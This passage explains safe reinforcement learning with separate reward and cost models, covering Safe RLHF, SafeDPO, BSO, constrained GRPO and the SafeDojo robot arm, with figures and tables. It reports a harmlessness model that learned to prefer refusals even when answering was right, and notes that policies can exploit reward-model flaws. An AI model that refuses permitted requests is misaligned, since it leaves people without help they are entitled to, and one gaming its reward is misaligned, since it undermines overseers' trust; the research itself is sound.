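For learners that do use such estimates, whether the safety estimate keeps learning matters more than whether it is separate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic and an ordinary Lagrangian learner both receive a cost when the policy takes an unsafe action, and can then raise their estimates of how unsafe it is. The Safety Transformer stays frozen during training, so if it permits an unsafe action once, it will permit it every time the same situation arises. But freezing protected Pong's Blocker from forgetting, and a model that keeps learning needs at least one failure, and probably several, before it can correct each error.

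## Separate reward and cost models for language models and robots

Chatbots and general-purpose robots often use one large pretrained network as the whole policy. Several methods for making these networks safe keep the single policy but train it on scores from two separate models, one that learns to score usefulness and another that learns to score harm.

The standard example for language models is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which adapts *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare two answers to the same request, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* replaces the single preference with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

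### From two labels to one policy

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house. Answer A explains how to pick the lock, and answer B declines and mentions the law. Annotators first check each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime, and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank the two answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In this example, they rank A higher for helpfulness and B higher for harmlessness, and mark only B as safe.

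The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings alone, by minimising

−log σ(R(more helpful) − R(less helpful))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The cost model C learns from the harm labels, and its loss has two extra terms:

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two answers, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term only orders the answers. Costs of 5 for A and 3 for B would satisfy it as well as 1 and −1, because the gap is 2 either way. The extra terms penalise 5 and 3 heavily, since B is harmless and should have a negative cost. The sign of C therefore shows whether an answer is harmful, and a higher C means a more harmful answer.

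Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead. The language model trains with PPO on reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier that changes by the rule

new λ = λ × exp(α × λ × (average cost − limit))

where α is a step size. The parcel robot's rule added to λ, but this one multiplies it, so λ never reaches zero.

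*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this an expected safety constraint. Because costs can be negative, very safe answers can offset a harmful one. For example, nine refusals with a cost of −5 each and one seriously harmful answer with a cost of 15 average −3, which meets a limit of −3.

### Three rounds of training

The team started with Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 chat model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. In each of three rounds, they collected new answers from the current model, labelled them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the model with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and added the successful ones to the data. They tightened the limit on average cost from 0 in the first round to −3 in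 the other two.

By the end, the share of answers that human labellers marked as harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the team converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. The final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268.

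To test the moving multiplier, the team kept the same kind of separate models but subtracted a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. They tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the middle weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the moving multiplier. The team also tried replacing the cost model with the raw output of a safe-or-unsafe classifier, which improved harmlessness much less. Training evidently benefited from a measure of how harmful an answer was, not only whether it was unsafe.

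### Whether one mixed label confuses people

An annotator who gives a single overall preference has to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for helpfulness, and different people will decide differently. Dai and colleagues checked this by having annotators relabel the first round's answers with one overall preference.

| Label | Agreement between annotators |
| --- | --- |
| One overall preference | 61.65% |
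| Helpfulness alone | 69.00% |
| Safety alone | 66.53% |

Two people picking between two answers at random would agree half the time, so these gains are larger than they look. In spot checks, the researchers also approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones.

In early consultations, some annotators struggled to understand the artificial split between the two qualities. For example, a detailed answer to a criminal request can count as "helpful". The team wrote two guides to explain the split and kept only 70 of about 200 candidates after a test. Some of the better agreement may come from the guides.

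A policy trained on the overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. This comparison can't show how much the labels contributed, because the number of models and the use of a multiplier also changed. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) collected both kinds of label for the same answers and also found that separate labels gave better results on both helpfulness and harmlessness. However, it too paired the single label with ordinary RLHF and the separate labels with Safe RLHF.

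Harm labels can be unreliable even when safety is modelled separately. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators rate harm inconsistently, and that the inconsistency is strongly related to how harmful a topic appears on average. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company could not fix the problem by screening annotators for these traits.

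### Whether it confuses models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both, then tested whether each model scored the right answer highest. They define *retention* as the share of items the mixed model got right among those that at least one specialised model got right. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests, which they take as evidence of substantial interference.

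The mixed model's low retention is weaker evidence than it seems. Averaged over the 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed model scored 50.3%, about one point below the helpfulness model's 51.3%, while the harmlessness model scored 43.9%. The low retention came largely from trick questions with superficially helpful wrong answers, where the harmlessness model did well and the helpfulness model did as badly as the mixed one. A designer who keeps two models benefits from that difference only if they know which one to trust on each question.

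Their analysis of the networks' neurons supports the interference account better. Nearly half of the neurons most active for helpfulness were also among the most active for harmlessness. When the researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from the helpfulness model into the mixed one, its scores moved in one direction. Copying the activity from the harmlessness model moved them in the opposite direction.

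The separate harmlessness model was seriously biased towards refusal. In one test, it preferred the answer to a refusal only 5.8% of the time when the language model should have answered, but it chose correctly 98.7% of the time when refusal was right. A model trained only to compare harm can learn that refusing is always better. Safe RLHF's limit on cost partly guards against this, because the multiplier on cost shrinks once average cost is low enough, and the reward for helpful answers then dominates.

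Separate labels can also make the reward model dangerous on its own. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, instructs labellers to ignore ethics and safety when scoring helpfulness. A detailed answer should score fairly high even if it raises ethical concerns, and a bare refusal scores 0. This keeps safety judgements out of the helpfulness labels, but the reward model can then favour harmful answers, just as the parcel robot's reward favours the short route. If the cost model misses some kind of harm, the reward model will reward the policy for it.

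### Keeping, changing or dropping the cost model

Some later methods keep both models but change the constraint or how it is enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with one that should hold with high confidence, and trains models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model frozen and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

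Other methods use neither a reward model nor a cost model. Training these models takes substantial resources, and *Suan* (2026) points out that a policy that depends on a reward model can learn to exploit its flaws. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) instead trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. For each pair, it minimises −log σ(u), where u measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred answer, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model.

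SafeDPO, a 2025 method, adds safety through the data:

- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the program swaps them.
- If both are unsafe, it drops the pair.
- If exactly one is unsafe, the loss becomes −log σ(u − M), so the policy has to favour the safe answer by an extra margin M.

In the locked-house example, the program would mark the refusal as the preferred answer, even though annotators found the lock-picking guide more helpful. Helpfulness and safety are still labelled separately, but they are combined in every step after labelling.

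In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show that SafeDPO's margin follows from subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe answer. They derive a family of losses from this idea, and the one they prefer gives extra weight to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. On models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, this loss gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than Safe RLHF or SafeDPO.

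The result suggests that a good policy can be trained without a separate cost model, but performance still depends on the size of the fixed penalty. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight values on the smaller model. A penalty of 30 worked best, and harmlessness got worse from 40 upwards. They still used a cost model for evaluation, scoring the answers with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. That cost model classifies about 86% of answers correctly on its own test data, so small differences between methods could reflect its errors.

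### SafeDojo: practising in imagined video

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same kind of separation to a robot arm that follows instructions such as "put the bowl on the plate" while avoiding an obstacle. Its policy is a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. The policy trains inside a world model built from a video generator to avoid real collisions.

The team first recorded 1,500 simulated attempts for each group of four tasks, half of them with collisions, and used these to train the world model and two judges. Training then repeats the following steps:

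1. The policy proposes eight small movements.
2. The *safety head* takes the world model's compressed picture of the scene and the proposed movements, and predicts the chance of touching the obstacle at each one.
3. The world model generates eight video frames showing what the movements would do.
4. The *success head* scores each frame for whether the robot has completed the task.
5. After repeating this to the end of the attempt, the program averages the success scores into a reward and the 16 highest contact probabilities into a cost.

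Averaging only the highest contact probabilities keeps a brief collision from being hidden by the many steps without contact. If 16 steps out of 240 have a contact probability of 0.9 and the rest have a probability of 0, the ordinary average is 0.06, well under the cost budget of 0.2, but the average of the top 16 is 0.9.

The policy makes 16 imagined attempts at the same task, and the program compares each with the group. This method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), needs no network to estimate future reward. The program standardises rewards and costs separately within the group, then subtracts η times the cost score from the reward score, where η is a Lagrange multiplier.

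Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the order of those steps matters. Suppose the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 10, the costs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the two are uncorrelated, and the designer gives each a weight of 0.5. If the program combines them before standardising, it divides the result by its standard deviation, about 5. The effective weight of the reward is then 0.5 × 10/5 = 1, and that of the cost is 0.5 × 0.1/5 = 0.01, so the cost has little influence even though the two signals were kept separate until then. Standardising first keeps both weights at 0.5. Girgis and colleagues report that this improved adherence to the constraints in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, without reducing performance.

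### What SafeDojo achieved

All methods below started from the same policy, trained to imitate collision-free demonstrations. Level I places the obstacle near the target object, as in training, and Level II places it further along the robot's path. *Safe success* means finishing the task without touching the obstacle. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Level I: task success | Level I: safe success | Level I: no collision | Level II: safe success | Real robot: safe success |
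| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 52.1 | 39.0 | 63.9 | 43.4 | 10 |
| AEGIS (filter added at run time) | 32.4 | 28.5 | 81.5 | 30.5 | 16 |
| SafeVLA (constrained training without a world model) | 54.3 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 36 |
| WMPO (world model, no safety signal) | 60.6 | 44.9 | 64.4 | 46.1 | 18 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 | 53.3 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 70 |

SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA on Level I comes mostly from finishing more tasks, since its collision-free rate was only 1.5 points higher. On Level II, the two methods tied. The comparison with WMPO is better evidence of the safety head's effect, because both methods train in a world model but only SafeDojo penalises contact. SafeDojo's collision-free rate was 8.4 points higher than WMPO's. The real-robot result is striking, but it is based on 50 trials per method.

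SafeDojo also needed fewer accidents, learning from 750 simulated collisions per task group, while SafeVLA had made 4,282 unsafe attempts by the end of training on one group. Neither the world model nor the safety head needed unsafe data from the real robot.

The team tested the method with parts removed on a single task. Without the safety head, safe success fell from 48% to 38%. With a fixed multiplier, task success rose from 60% to 68%, while safe success fell from 48% to 46%, a difference small enough to be chance. The team did not test a version with one head trained to predict a combined score for success and safety, so the experiments don't show whether two separate heads work better than one.

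The multiplier adapts slowly. Each update moves it by 0.05 × (average cost − 0.2), and training lasts only 20 to 100 updates. Even if the average cost were 0.4, double the budget, 20 updates would raise the multiplier by only 0.2. The results therefore depended heavily on its starting value. On the same task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6, so the designer is still largely tuning a fixed penalty by hand.

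### Signals to inspect, but no brake

Separate models let a designer see whether the reward model or the cost model is failing. In Safe RLHF, the first cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe with 95.6% accuracy, but the second was only 84.5% accurate on the harder data from its round. With a single preference model, one overall score would have hidden that drop. The designer can also change the balance between reward and safety by adjusting the cost limit and retraining the policy, without paying annotators to relabel the data.

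None of this stops a bad action once the policy is in use. Safe RLHF's language model answers without a separate safety check, and Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after it. Their cost model could serve as a crude check, but a model accurate enough to guide training on average can still be too inaccurate to judge single answers. Suppose it classifies 86% of both harmful and harmless answers correctly and screens 10,000 answers, of which 245 are harmful. It would catch about 211 of the harmful answers but also block about 1,366 harmless ones.

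SafeDojo's safety head needs only the current scene and the proposed movements, so in principle it could block a movement before the robot makes it, though the team did not test this. On held-out data, the head scored a step with contact higher than a step without contact 91% to 97% of the time, but the finished policies still hit the obstacle in 27% of Level I episodes.

The filter in the comparison, AEGIS, uses the measured geometry of the scene instead of a learned judgement. It cut the starting policy's collisions from 36% of episodes to 18.5%, the lowest rate of any method in the comparison, but also reduced its task success from 52% to 32%. The policy had never trained with the filter on, and the drone experiments showed how much that can hurt performance. *SafeDojo* recommends combining its training with run-time monitoring and human oversight, but nobody has measured how its policy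 performs with a filter.
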